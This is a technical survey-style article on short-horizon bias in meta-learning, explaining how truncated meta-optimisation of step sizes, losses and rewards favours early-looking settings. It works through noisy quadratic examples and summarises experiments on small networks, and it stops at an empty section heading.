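# Short-horizon bias when losses, rewards and step sizes are learned by truncated meta-optimization

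## How a learning rule is trained, and where truncation enters

Short-horizon bias is a systematic error in meta-learning, in which one optimization process tunes the rule by which another learns. Training a neural network involves choices that the training itself does not settle, such as how large a step to take at each update, which loss function to reduce and which behavior to reward. People usually make these choices by hand and revise them after seeing the result. In meta-learning, a second optimizer runs the training, scores the outcome and adjusts the choices. A full training run can take many thousands of updates, so the second optimizer usually scores a much shorter one and ends up with settings that look good early. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. When they tuned step sizes on runs of 100 steps,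 the resulting step sizes were too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

### The inner and outer loops

The ordinary training is the inner loop. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the state of the learner after $t$ updates (its weights, plus any running averages that its optimizer keeps), and let $\eta$ stand for the meta-parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the learning rule. Each update computes the new state from the old one:

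$$\theta_t = \Phi(\theta_{t-1}, \eta), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The full horizon $T$ is the number of updates for which someone will use the rule in practice. The outer loop sets $\eta$, runs the inner loop, scores the resulting learner, changes $\eta$ and starts again. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* that $\eta$ may belong to the optimization algorithm or to the objective that the algorithm reduces.

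The simplest case is learning a step size, $\eta$. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient of the loss $L$ by $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights, so $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$. The step size can stay fixed for the whole run, or a schedule can set a different one for each part of the run.

An outer loop can also learn the loss. In *Online Loss Function Learning*, Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace the usual loss with a small neural network that takes the correct label and the model's prediction and returns a number. Inner training reduces this number, which serves only to steer the training. The outer loop changes the loss network's weights, which are $\eta$ here, so that inner training lowers the ordinary loss.

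Rewards can be learned in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and the reward it trains on need not be the one its designer cares about. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) adds a learned intrinsic reward to the extrinsic reward that defines the task. The agent is trained to increase the sum of the two, while the intrinsic reward is trained to increase only the extrinsic reward. Because every real agent has limited memory, data and computing power, it may earn more of the reward its designer cares about by training on a different one. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states is an example designed by hand.

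In all three cases the designer's aim has the same form. Let $J(\theta)$ be the designer's own score, with lower values better (for a reward, take the negative). The full meta-objective is

$$F_T(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta_T(\eta))\right],$$

where the average runs over random initial weights, the order of the data and, if there are several, the tasks. The truncated version stops the run after $K$ updates, with $K$ much smaller than $T$:

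$$F_K(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta_K(\eta))\right].$$

Some researchers score the whole learning curve instead of its end point. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) add up the returns of every policy the agent passes through. This sum reasonably gives credit for fast learning as well as a good final result. The objective is truncated only if the sum stops early.

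### The meta-gradient as a sum over past updates

Many outer loops follow the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to $\eta$, the meta-gradient (other names are hypergradient and outer-gradient). Since every update used $\eta$, every update contributes. Franceschi and colleagues derive the sum by differentiating the update rule once:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta} = A_t \frac{d\theta_{t-1}}{d\eta} + B_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \theta_{t-1}}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \eta}.$$

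Here $B_t$ is the direct effect of $\eta$ on update $t$, and $A_t$ describes how a change that was already there before update $t$ carries through it. Substituting the equation into itself, back to the start of the run, gives

$$\frac{dJ(\theta_T)}{d\eta} = \nabla J(\theta_T) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\right) B_t.$$

Each term takes the direct effect of one update and follows it through all the later updates to the final score. For a step size and a run of two updates, with $g_t$ the gradient of the training loss at $\theta_t$ and $H_1$ its matrix of second derivatives at $\theta_1$, the sum is short enough to write out:

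$$\frac{dJ(\theta_2)}{d\eta} = -\nabla J(\theta_2)\left[(I - \eta H_1)\, g_0 + g_1\right].$$

The gradient from the last update enters unchanged. The gradient from the update before it is first multiplied by $(I - \eta H_1)$, and in a run of 10,000 updates the oldest gradient is multiplied by 9,999 such factors. In reinforcement learning, $\eta$ also changes which data the agent collects. Vuorio and colleagues show that an exact meta-gradient needs extra terms to account for this, and that most algorithms omit them.

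### Truncating the score and truncating the gradient

The literature often uses one name, truncation bias or short-horizon bias, for two errors that are worth keeping apart.

A truncated score replaces $F_T$ with $F_K$, so the outer loop optimizes a different function. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* that the surface computed from short runs differs from the full one and may have different minima. More accurate gradients do not fix this, and neither does a gradient-free search that tries many candidates and keeps whichever is best after $K$ steps, because both approaches still optimize $F_K$.

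Wu and colleagues computed exact derivatives and gave the outer loop far more computation than anyone would use in practice, so that they could attribute any failure to the meta-objective. They also warn, rightly it seems, that a weak outer optimizer may get stuck at settings that happen to work well, and that improving the optimizer would then make the final result worse.

A truncated gradient, by contrast, leaves the score at step $T$ and drops the old influences. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, run all $T$ updates, score the final state, and keep only the last $K$ terms of the sum. When the inner loss has curvature of at least $a$ in every direction and the inner step size $\gamma$ is small enough, they prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to

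$$\frac{(1-\gamma a)^K}{\gamma a}.$$

Old influences fade because training contracts toward the same minimum from wherever it stood before. How quickly they fade depends heavily on the flattest direction. Fifty updates shrink an influence to about half a percent of its size when $\gamma a = 0.1$, but leave about 95 percent of it when $\gamma a = 0.001$. Neural networks usually have nearly flat directions beside steep ones, so the theorem guarantees little for them. Shaban and colleagues nevertheless found that truncation often matched exact gradients in half the computing time. *PERK* (2025), a method that treats reasoning over long contexts as learning at test time, still uses truncation to save memory, running all its inner updates but differentiating only through the last few.

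The two truncations keep opposite ends of the run, since $F_K$ depends on the first $K$ updates and the truncated gradient at $T$ depends on the last $K$. Many systems use both. In reinforcement learning, Vuorio and colleagues note that a short window makes the derivatives wrong and separately modifies the objective "even before backpropagation".

### Why cutting a run into segments makes it greedy

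The usual way to combine them is to cut one long run into segments of $K$ updates, score each segment, and adjust $\eta$ after each. At first sight this loses nothing. If $T = MK$, the total improvement is exactly the sum of the improvements in the segments:

$$J(\theta_T) - J(\theta_0) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \left[J(\theta_{(m+1)K}) - J(\theta_{mK})\right].$$

Truncation enters when the gradient is computed. Each segment's gradient is computed with its starting state held fixed, so it omits how one segment's settings affect the gains available in the next. A correct procedure would choose a segment's settings by the score that training eventually reaches from the segment's end state, but the segmented procedure uses the score at that end state instead. Settings that raise the loss for a while but let the learner improve much more later therefore get no credit for that later improvement.

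Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, define greediness as replacing one long problem with a sequence of independent short ones, and they argue that it "fundamentally solves for the wrong objective". One can at least try to estimate what the short problems leave out. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, differentiate through only a limited number of policy updates, but they train a separate network to predict the reward still to come in the agent's lifetime, so the objective still accounts for the whole lifetime.

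Training on short segments can leave a step size worse than it was at the start. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) tuned the step size of Adam, a widely used optimizer, for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Every inner run had 10,000 updates, and the step size began close to its best value. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the step size, moving it away from the optimum, and the outer loss rose. With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 updates, it raised the step size and the outer loss fell. Gradients from the early part of a run strongly favored a larger step size, while those from the later part weakly favored a smaller one. Added together, the gradients from short segments were anti-correlated with the true gradient.

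A greedy procedure can still work well. Raymond and colleagues adjust their learned loss after every inner update, using the ordinary loss one update later, which is the shortest possible horizon. This learned loss still beat one that they had tuned on the first steps of training and then frozen. A rule that keeps adapting is at least tested on the later stages of training.

### Why people truncate anyway

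One reason to truncate is memory. The standard way to compute a meta-gradient works backward through the run and needs the stored state of every update, so its memory use grows with $K$. Micaelli and Storkey estimated in 2020 that a modern graphics processor could hold about 10 updates of a large network, while a common image-classification problem takes about 10,000. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) reduce the memory needed by saving a few states and recomputing the rest by replaying parts of the training. This takes extra computation, but storage grows only with the logarithm of $T$. They report exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of steps.

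Training time is harder to reduce. An outer loop that waits for the end of training makes one update per run, and it may need thousands of updates. Splitting a 10,000-step run into 50-step segments gives it 200 updates in roughly the time it would otherwise take to make one. Searches without gradients have the same problem. According to Raymond and colleagues, evolutionary methods for learning a loss typically keep 25 to 100 candidates over 25 to 100 rounds, which requires 625 to 10,000 training runs. Such methods therefore score a candidate after 1,000 steps or fewer.

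The third reason for truncation is that long products of the matrices $A_t$ can explode. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) lists this problem alongside memory use and slow updates. It also introduces an estimator that works on short segments but removes the gradient error that truncation causes.

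A correct gradient estimator does not determine which horizons the outer loop scores. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use that estimator to train learned optimizers, which are neural networks that compute the weight updates of other networks. They still describe the field's training methods as "biased toward short-unroll learning". It is common to draw the length of each inner run at random, with probability proportional to one over the length. If the lengths range from 100 to 10,000, half of all runs stop before step 1,000. Each run also starts from new random weights, so the outer loop keeps spending compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well.

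### Short-horizon bias, defined

Let $\eta_K$ be the setting that minimizes $F_K$ and $\eta_T$ the one that minimizes $F_T$. Short-horizon bias is the systematic preference for $\eta_K$ over $\eta_T$ that comes from scoring after $K$ steps, and its cost is

$$\Delta = F_T(\eta_K) - F_T(\eta_T).$$

This gap cannot be negative. It is a bias rather than noise because both objectives are already averages, so more runs or a better outer optimizer bring the result closer to $\eta_K$ without changing $\Delta$. By this definition, truncating only the gradient is a different error, even if it sometimes leads to similar settings. Wu and colleagues used the term for step sizes, where the bias arises because a smaller step immediately reduces noise in the weights but slows progress only later. Others have since extended the term to losses and much else.

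The truncated score is thus a proxy for the final one. It applies the designer's own score to the real learner on the real task, only too early, so each measurement is correct but the ranking of settings can be wrong. Suppose one setting brings the loss to 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.4 after 10,000, while another brings it to 0.8 and then 0.1. The first setting ranks higher at 100 steps, even though the second ends with a lower loss. This happens whenever two learning curves cross between $K$ and $T$. Wu and colleagues show it on a simple simulated problem. Small step sizes scored better right after a stretch of training at a fixed step size, but when the same runs continued for just 50 more updates with a shrinking step size, those that had started with larger step sizes scored better.

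Whether the curves cross in a given problem has to be tested, and the evidence is uneven. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports a test on training runs short enough to differentiate in full. Full-horizon gradients gave substantially better final results than short-horizon ones on small regression datasets, but the results were much closer on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) argues that the bias has appeared mainly in optimizer settings such as the step size, and that earlier work on learning other structures saw little of it. That argument defends the paper's own method, and not noticing a bias is weaker evidence than testing for one. Raymond and colleagues call the bias severe for learned losses, but they rely on Wu and colleagues' results for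 step sizes.

A short horizon is also appropriate in some cases. In few-shot learning, a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples, in perhaps ten updates. The outer loop can run all ten, so $K = T$, the two objectives coincide, and the bias is, in Wu and colleagues' words, "by definition not an issue". If the resulting rule is then used to train for 10,000 updates, $K$ is still ten but $T$ is 10,000, so the objectives no longer coincide.

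## A solvable example: step sizes on a noisy quadratic

Usually one has to run training to the end to find out whether two learning curves cross. Wu and colleagues also studied the noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point moves a little at every update, for which a few lines of algebra give the whole learning curve. The problem has no neural network or data set, yet optimizing over a short horizon still gives step sizes that are far too small, and the algebra shows why.

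### The model

The learner has one weight $\theta_i$ for each direction $i$. At each update it sees the loss

$$\hat L(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - c_i)^2 .$$

The curvature is $h_i$, so the bowl is steep where $h_i$ is large and nearly flat where it is small. The minimum $c_i$ is redrawn at every update from a distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. This randomness models the effect of mini-batches, the small random samples of training examples used to compute each gradient. The loss on a mini-batch has roughly the right shape, but its minimum is slightly displaced.

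Averaged over the draws, the loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(\theta_i^2+\sigma_i^2)$. Nothing the learner does can remove the $\sigma_i^2$ part. What remains is the excess loss,

$$\tfrac12\sum_i h_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2],$$

where $A_i$ is the expected squared distance from the optimum in direction $i$.

Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012) introduced this model in *No More Pesky Learning Rates* because they wanted to replace hand tuning with a formula that sets the step size at each update from the curvature and the noise. Wu and colleagues used the model to study how well such a formula performs over a long run. They considered a quadratic a reasonable stand-in for a network because methods that repeatedly minimize a quadratic approximation of the loss had trained networks in orders of magnitude fewer updates. More recently, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic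 System* (2026) fits an elaborated version to large models and finds it practically sufficient to describe networks trained with Adam.

### One update and the greedy step size

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on the noisy gradient, here $h_i(\theta_i-c_i)$. With the step size written $\alpha$, one update gives

$$\theta_i' = (1-\alpha h_i)\,\theta_i + \alpha h_i c_i .$$

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the change in $A_i$. The cross term vanishes, because $c_i$ has mean zero and does not depend on $\theta_i$:

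$$A_i' = (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + (\alpha h_i)^2 \sigma_i^2 .$$

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, $A_i$ settles at $\alpha h_i\sigma_i^2/(2-\alpha h_i)$, a noise floor that rises with the step size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, write out the loss after any number of updates and also conclude that a larger step reaches its floor sooner, but the floor is higher.

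The greedy step size minimizes the excess loss after the next update, which is the horizon $K=1$. That loss is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\left[(1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i+\alpha^2h_i^2\sigma_i^2\right],$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)} .$$

Schaul and colleagues derived this formula, and Wu and colleagues extended it to include momentum. A direction contributes to the loss in proportion to $h_i$, but to the numerator in proportion to $h_i^2$. A flat direction can therefore account for most of the loss and have almost no effect on the step size. This is reasonable for a single update, which can hardly change the error in a flat direction. Schaul and colleagues recommended the shared step size especially for badly conditioned problems, meaning those with very unequal curvatures, but over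 a long run it does worst on these problems.

### When the greedy choice is also the best one

With only one direction, the greedy step size is $A/(h(A+\sigma^2))$. Substituting it into the update gives $A' = A\sigma^2/(A+\sigma^2)$, or

$$\frac{1}{A'} = \frac1A + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} .$$

Wu and colleagues prove by induction that this schedule gives the lowest possible loss at every horizon $T$. This holds because one number, $A$, fully describes the learner's state. Whatever step sizes follow, a smaller $A$ now never leads to a larger $A$ later, so accepting a higher loss in the meantime cannot reduce the final loss.

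The same holds in many directions if the problem is spherical, meaning that curvature and noise are equal in all of them, though equal curvature alone is enough. The sum of the $A_i$ then follows the one-direction equation, with the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$ as its noise, and the loss depends only on the sum of the $A_i$.

Greedy choices are also optimal without noise, provided that the outer loop chooses momentum greedily too. Momentum adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous update to the current one. Martens and Grosse (2015) show in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* that choosing $\alpha$ and $\mu$ together to minimize a noiseless quadratic at each update is equivalent to the conjugate gradient method. No gradient-based method can reach a lower loss in the same number of updates, so the settings that minimize the loss at each update also minimize the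 final loss.

Without momentum, greedy step sizes can be suboptimal even when there is no noise. In one example, a quadratic has curvatures 1 and 0.001 in two directions, and gradient descent starts at distances 1 and 100 from the minimum along them, where the loss is 5.5. A step size of 1 removes the error in the steep direction, and a step size of 1,000 at the next update removes the error in the flat one, so two updates of plain gradient descent can reach the minimum exactly. Two greedy updates without momentum leave a loss of about 4.5.

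*Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026) reviews a long line of results on the same point. Young found in 1953 that, for noiseless quadratics, the schedule with the best worst-case guarantee changes the step size from one update to the next. The number of updates it needs grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, while for the best constant step size it grows with the ratio itself. Something similar holds for other convex losses. If the curvature lies between 1 and 4, the step size with the best one-step guarantee is 0.4, and each update cuts the distance to the optimum to at most 0.6 of its previous value. Alternating between 1/3 and 1/2 lowers that bound to about 0.577 per update on average.

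Short-horizon bias requires noise when the outer loop tunes step size and momentum together, but it can occur without noise when the loop tunes only the step size. Wu and colleagues tuned both in their noiseless experiment and concluded more generally that the bias requires noise.

### Two directions, worked through

We now add noise to the same two-direction example, with $h=(1,\,0.001)$, $\sigma^2=(1,\,0)$ and $A=(1,\,10{,}000)$. The excess loss starts at 0.5 in the steep direction and 5 in the flat one. The flat direction accounts for 91 percent of the loss but only 0.01 of the 1.01 in the numerator of the greedy formula. The steep direction therefore almost entirely determines the first greedy step size, which is $1.01/2.00001$, or about 0.5.

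The table compares the greedy schedule with a constant step size of 1.

| Updates | Greedy: steep | Greedy: flat | Greedy: total | α = 1: steep | α = 1: flat | α = 1: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 0.500 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| 56 | 0.010 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 0.500 | 4.47 | 4.97 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 0.500 | 3.35 | 3.85 |
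| 1,000 | 0.005 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0.500 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

The greedy schedule has a lower loss than $\alpha=1$ for the first 56 updates, so any outer loop that compared them before then would select it. Its lead comes entirely from the steep direction, where it removes 91 percent of the loss in ten updates. This requires cutting the step size to about 0.09, and by update 200 the schedule has cut it to about 0.02. Steps that small barely reduce the error in the flat direction. With $\alpha=1$, the steep direction makes no progress because each update replaces the old error with a fresh draw of noise, but the error in the flat direction shrinks by 0.1 percent per update. The greedy schedule would need roughly 160,000 updates to reduce the flat-direction error as much as $\alpha=1$ does in 1,000.

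The greedy schedule never recovers, because its step size depends on its own success. Write $\varepsilon = h_2^2A_2$ for the flat direction's share of the numerator, which is 0.01 at the start. Leaving out a term of about one part in 100,000, the steep direction follows

$$A_1' = \frac{A_1+\varepsilon^2}{1+A_1},$$

which settles at $A_1=\varepsilon$. The greedy step size there is about $2\varepsilon$, or 0.02. A larger step would lower the loss in the flat direction by a little and raise it in the steep direction by more, so at every single update 0.02 really is the best choice.

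A schedule chosen over a longer horizon can have both gains. One such schedule keeps $\alpha=1$ for 990 updates and then takes ten greedy ones. In those last ten updates the loss in the steep direction falls from 0.5 to 0.045. The loss in the flat direction ends at 0.69, so the total is about 0.73. Ten greedy updates are enough to remove most of the noise in the steep direction because each adds about 1 to $1/A_1$. After $k$ of them, $A_1$ is about $1/k$ or less, however large it was before, so the earlier noise has almost no effect on the final loss. By contrast, lost progress in the flat direction could not be made up in the last ten updates with any step size that keeps the steep direction stable.

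A more extreme schedule, with $\alpha=1.9$ for 980 updates followed by 20 greedy ones, ends at a loss of about 0.14. During the run, however, the loss in the steep direction alone reaches 9.5, well above the total initial loss. Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they optimized schedules numerically. They capped the step size so that the loss in each direction could not exceed its starting value, since a real network might not recover from such an increase. In this example the cap is exactly $\alpha=1$.

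The example also quantifies short-horizon bias. Suppose the outer loop tunes one fixed step size by the score after $K$ updates, and someone then uses that step size for 1,000 updates. With $K=20$, the outer loop picks about 0.13, and the final loss is 3.89. With $K=50$, it picks 0.55, and the final loss is 1.85. With $K=1{,}000$, it picks 1.07, and the final loss is 1.16. The short horizon therefore increases the final loss by $\Delta \approx 2.7$ for $K=20$ and $\Delta \approx 0.7$ for $K=50$.

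Setting the noise in the flat direction to zero simplifies the arithmetic and barely changes the losses. Under Wu and colleagues' scaling, its variance would be $1/h_2 = 1{,}000$, which would add less than 0.001 to any loss in the table.

In his lecture *Closing Thoughts* (2021), Grosse, who co-wrote the original analysis, calls progress in low-curvature directions "invisible" if one measures only the short-term loss. He wonders whether an outer loop could do better by also measuring something else, but does not say what. In the two-direction example, it could track $A_2$. But in a network, nobody knows the distance to the optimum along each flat direction, and there may be thousands of these directions.

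### The thousand-dimensional run

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison in 1,000 dimensions for $T=250$ updates. They took the curvatures from a distribution on which conjugate gradient converges as slowly as possible, and set $\sigma_i^2=1/h_i$. For step size and momentum, they compared a greedy schedule, the best fixed pair of values, and a schedule they optimized for the loss at update 250 by differentiating through the whole run.

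| Schedule | Expected loss after 250 updates |
|---|---|
| Optimized for update 250 | 4.25 |
| Best fixed step size and momentum | 42.19 |
| Greedy | 63.86 |

These figures must be excess losses, because the irreducible loss alone would be 500. The greedy schedule ends with fifteen times the excess loss of the optimized one, and even a well-chosen constant step size beats the greedy schedule. The optimization found only a local optimum, so a better schedule might exist under the same cap, but it could not be much better. According to Zhang and colleagues, when noise and curvature match in this way, no optimizer can be expected to get below $d/2N$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of samples, which gives 2 here.

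The team also tracked the 50 steepest and the 50 flattest directions separately and found the same pattern as in the small example. Under the optimized schedule, the high step size reduced the loss in the flat directions, while the loss in the steep directions hardly fell at first. After about 50 updates the step size began to shrink, and both the loss in the steep directions and the total loss dropped sharply. The greedy schedule cut both step size and momentum very early, which reduced the loss in the steep directions immediately, but progress then stalled.

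As a control, they set $\sigma_i^2=0$ and left the curvatures unchanged. The greedy schedule matched the optimized one, as the link with conjugate gradients predicts, and both kept step size and momentum nearly constant. Because the control changes only the noise, it rules out unequal curvature alone as the cause of the gap, at least when the outer loop can tune momentum too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later solved for the best schedule in much more detail in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*. They study a regression problem with infinitely many directions, whose curvatures fall off as a power law, and split the final loss into error that training has not yet removed and leftover noise from earlier steps. For hard tasks, in which much of the signal lies in flat directions, the best schedule stays at the largest stable step size for most of the run and decays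 only near the end. For easy tasks, it decays from the beginning.

Both solutions depend on the length of the run. Li and colleagues prove that a schedule whose shape is a fixed, non-increasing function of the step number improves more slowly with the length of training than the best schedule does, even if one retunes its overall scale for every length. A decay schedule tuned on short runs and only rescaled for long ones is therefore likely to fall short of the best schedule.

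### What the model leaves out

Wu and colleagues assume that the noise is diagonal, so that draws of the minimum in different directions are uncorrelated, and they flag this assumption as nontrivial. It looks harmless here, because correlations between directions don't affect the expected loss when all directions share one step size. The expected loss contains only the $A_i$, and the equation for $A_i$ contains only the variance of the noise along direction $i$.

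The amount of noise in each direction matters more. The explanation holds only if steep directions are noisy enough that a smaller step immediately lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested on real networks the usual assumption that the variance of the gradient equals the curvature. The match was close for a convolutional network, a common design for images, and moderate for a transformer, the design behind language models. They also found that curvatures proportional to $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ resembled those they estimated for a convolutional network. With such curvatures, there are a few steep directions and thousands of flat ones that together matter a great deal, and the greedy choice does badly under these conditions.

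The model also assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. In *Stochasticity and Parellelism* (2021), Grosse points out that this assumption fails for a network large enough to fit every training example. Near such a solution, the same weights fit all the examples, so the noise shrinks toward zero and SGD can converge exponentially fast on the training set, which the noisy quadratic rules out. He does not think this invalidates the model, because held-out loss usually behaves more as the model predicts.

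The greedy step size can be far too small even when the noise fades as the learner approaches the solution. *The High Line* (Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case in least-squares regression with perfectly accurate labels, where the only noise comes from seeing one example at a time. It shows that picking the step size that lowers the loss most at each update can be arbitrarily slower than using the best fixed step size. If half of the curvatures are 1 and half are 0.001, the paper's formulas put the greedy step size between 0.002 and 0.004 in the long run, while a good fixed one is about 2, which is 500 to 1,000 times larger. This strongly supports the explanation based on noise and uneven curvature, since it comes from a different noise model and a separate derivation.

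Fixed curvature is the assumption that fits networks least well, because a network's $h_i$ change in response to the step size. In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) trained networks using the full data set for every update, which removed sampling noise. They let two classical rules choose the step size, one of which minimized a quadratic approximation of the loss at each update. Both rules eventually did worse than a well-tuned constant step size, even where they had reduced the loss faster early on. The step size they chose fell by three orders of magnitude while the largest curvature kept growing.

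Their explanation starts from the fact that gradient descent becomes unstable in a direction once $\alpha h$ exceeds 2. With a constant step size, the curvature of a network tends to rise until it reaches that limit. The weights then oscillate along the steepest direction, which pushes the curvature back down. A greedy rule keeps the step size below the limit, so the oscillations never start and the curvature keeps rising, which forces the rule to choose smaller and smaller steps. When Roulet and colleagues doubled the greedy step size, which puts it at the limit, training went better than with either the greedy rule or the constant step size.

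So greedy step sizes can fail in real networks for a reason that the noisy quadratic does not include. Both this mechanism and noise make the steps too small. The model's prediction is therefore more likely to hold in real networks, but a collapse in the tuned step size does not by itself prove that noise was the cause.

### Preconditioning and large batches

If the bias needs both noise and uneven curvature, removing either one should help. Wu and colleagues suggest using a good preconditioner to even out the curvature or large batches to reduce the noise. They present this as grounds for optimism but add that nobody had yet shown it to work with existing optimizers.

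A preconditioner rescales the gradient to take larger steps in flat directions and smaller steps in steep ones. In the model, a perfect preconditioner solves the problem completely, because dividing each component of the gradient by its curvature makes the curvature 1 in every direction, and the greedy schedule is optimal in that case. If noise and curvature match as Zhang and colleagues assume, the greedy schedule then brings the excess loss down to about $d/2t$ after $t$ updates, which is their lower bound for any optimizer.

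Practical preconditioners only approximate this. Zhang and colleagues show that a partial preconditioner speeds up convergence but raises the noise floor, because it amplifies the noise in flat directions along with the signal. The outer loop must therefore still lower the step size at the right time. Adam is a rough preconditioner, and it still has a global step size to set. Grosse adds that an outer loop that can rescale a preconditioner can thereby change the step size. He expects the same bias in the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator, and in any learned optimizer that can express a step size in some form.

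Averaging over a batch divides $\sigma_i^2$ by the batch size. In the two-direction example, a batch of 100 raises the first greedy step size from 0.5 to 1, and after 1,000 updates the greedy schedule reaches a loss of about 1.35 instead of 4.78, using a hundred times as many gradients. A constant $\alpha=1$ also gains from the larger batch and ends at 0.68, about half the greedy schedule's loss. As the error in the flat direction shrinks, even a small amount of noise eventually dominates the greedy formula again.

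Zhang and colleagues optimized 50-piece step-size schedules for the noisy quadratic at many batch sizes. With small batches, the best schedules stayed high for most of the run, then decayed roughly exponentially, and reached the target loss in far fewer updates than any fixed step size. With very large batches, they gave no improvement over a fixed step size. An outer loop would therefore not need to time a decay when batches are very large, though it could still choose a constant step size that is too small.

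## Learning-rate schedules for real networks

An outer loop with a short horizon cuts the step size too early on the noisy quadratic. Wu and colleagues looked for the same failure in neural networks, first by fitting a whole schedule in advance and then by adjusting the step size during training. The networks were small even for 2018, but few later experiments isolate the effect of the horizon as cleanly.

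### A schedule fitted in advance

The first network had two hidden layers of 100 units and classified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its step size followed the schedule

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the initial step size and a larger exponent $\beta$ means faster decay. The outer loop tuned these two numbers, while momentum stayed at 0.9. Each meta-gradient took one training run of 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates, and the outer loop followed 5,000 meta-gradients. The team also scored 2,500 random pairs of $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$ to map the meta-objective, and took the best schedule for each horizon from that map. This avoided the trouble that the gradient search ran into at 20,000 updates. At the shorter horizons, searches from several random starting points converged on what looked like the global optimum.

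Longer horizons favored slower decay. The best $\beta$ for 100 updates was more than 100 times the best $\beta$ for 20,000. After 20,000 updates, the network's training loss was over 1,000 times as high under the schedule tuned on 100 updates as under the one tuned on all 20,000. In general, the short-horizon schedules gave lower loss at first but higher loss later.

The gap in test error was much smaller. Wu and colleagues call it "less drastic" without giving a figure, but the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones. Training loss on an easy problem can keep falling toward zero long after test error has leveled off, so the factor of 1,000 probably overstates the practical damage.

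The formula for the schedule also accounts for much of the difference in $\beta$. After 100 updates, $t/5000$ is only 0.02, so a tenfold decay by then needs $\beta \approx 116$, while a tenfold decay over 20,000 updates needs only about 1.4. An outer loop that fitted the same decay into each horizon would therefore choose an exponent about 80 times larger for the shorter one. With $\beta = 116$, the step size at update 5,000 is about $10^{-35}$ of its initial value, and training has stopped. An outer loop that keeps adjusting the step size during training avoids the objection that nobody should continue a 100-step schedule for 20,000 steps.

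### Adjusting the step size during training

For the online experiment, Wu and colleagues used a similar MNIST network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes. After every 10 ordinary updates, the outer loop started from the current weights, simulated five updates ahead, and changed the step size and momentum to lower the resulting loss. It repeated this 100 times before ordinary training resumed, or 50 simulated updates for each real one. After 25,000 real updates, they stopped adjusting the settings this way and trained for another 25,000 with an exponentially shrinking step size.

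The step size collapsed from every starting value tested, and progress became very slow in some runs. A hand-tuned constant step size did far better. Because runs with widely different initial settings behaved alike, the collapse is unlikely to be due to an unlucky start or an unfinished search.

Wu and colleagues used exact derivatives and heavy computation to rule out an unfinished search. Their method is a version of stochastic meta-descent, a 1999 algorithm that saves computation by using approximate derivatives and by accumulating them while the weights and step sizes are both changing. Both shortcuts bias the meta-gradient. Because Wu and colleagues had only two numbers to tune, it was practical to carry exact derivatives forward with training, without storing the network's earlier states.

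They warn, based on their own early trials, that a better outer optimizer can make the final result worse. Tuning a weak outer optimizer until the final loss looks good would amount to tuning the step size indirectly. Good results from a short-horizon method that takes only a few outer updates are therefore weak evidence that its meta-objective is sound.

### When the lookahead reuses one mini-batch

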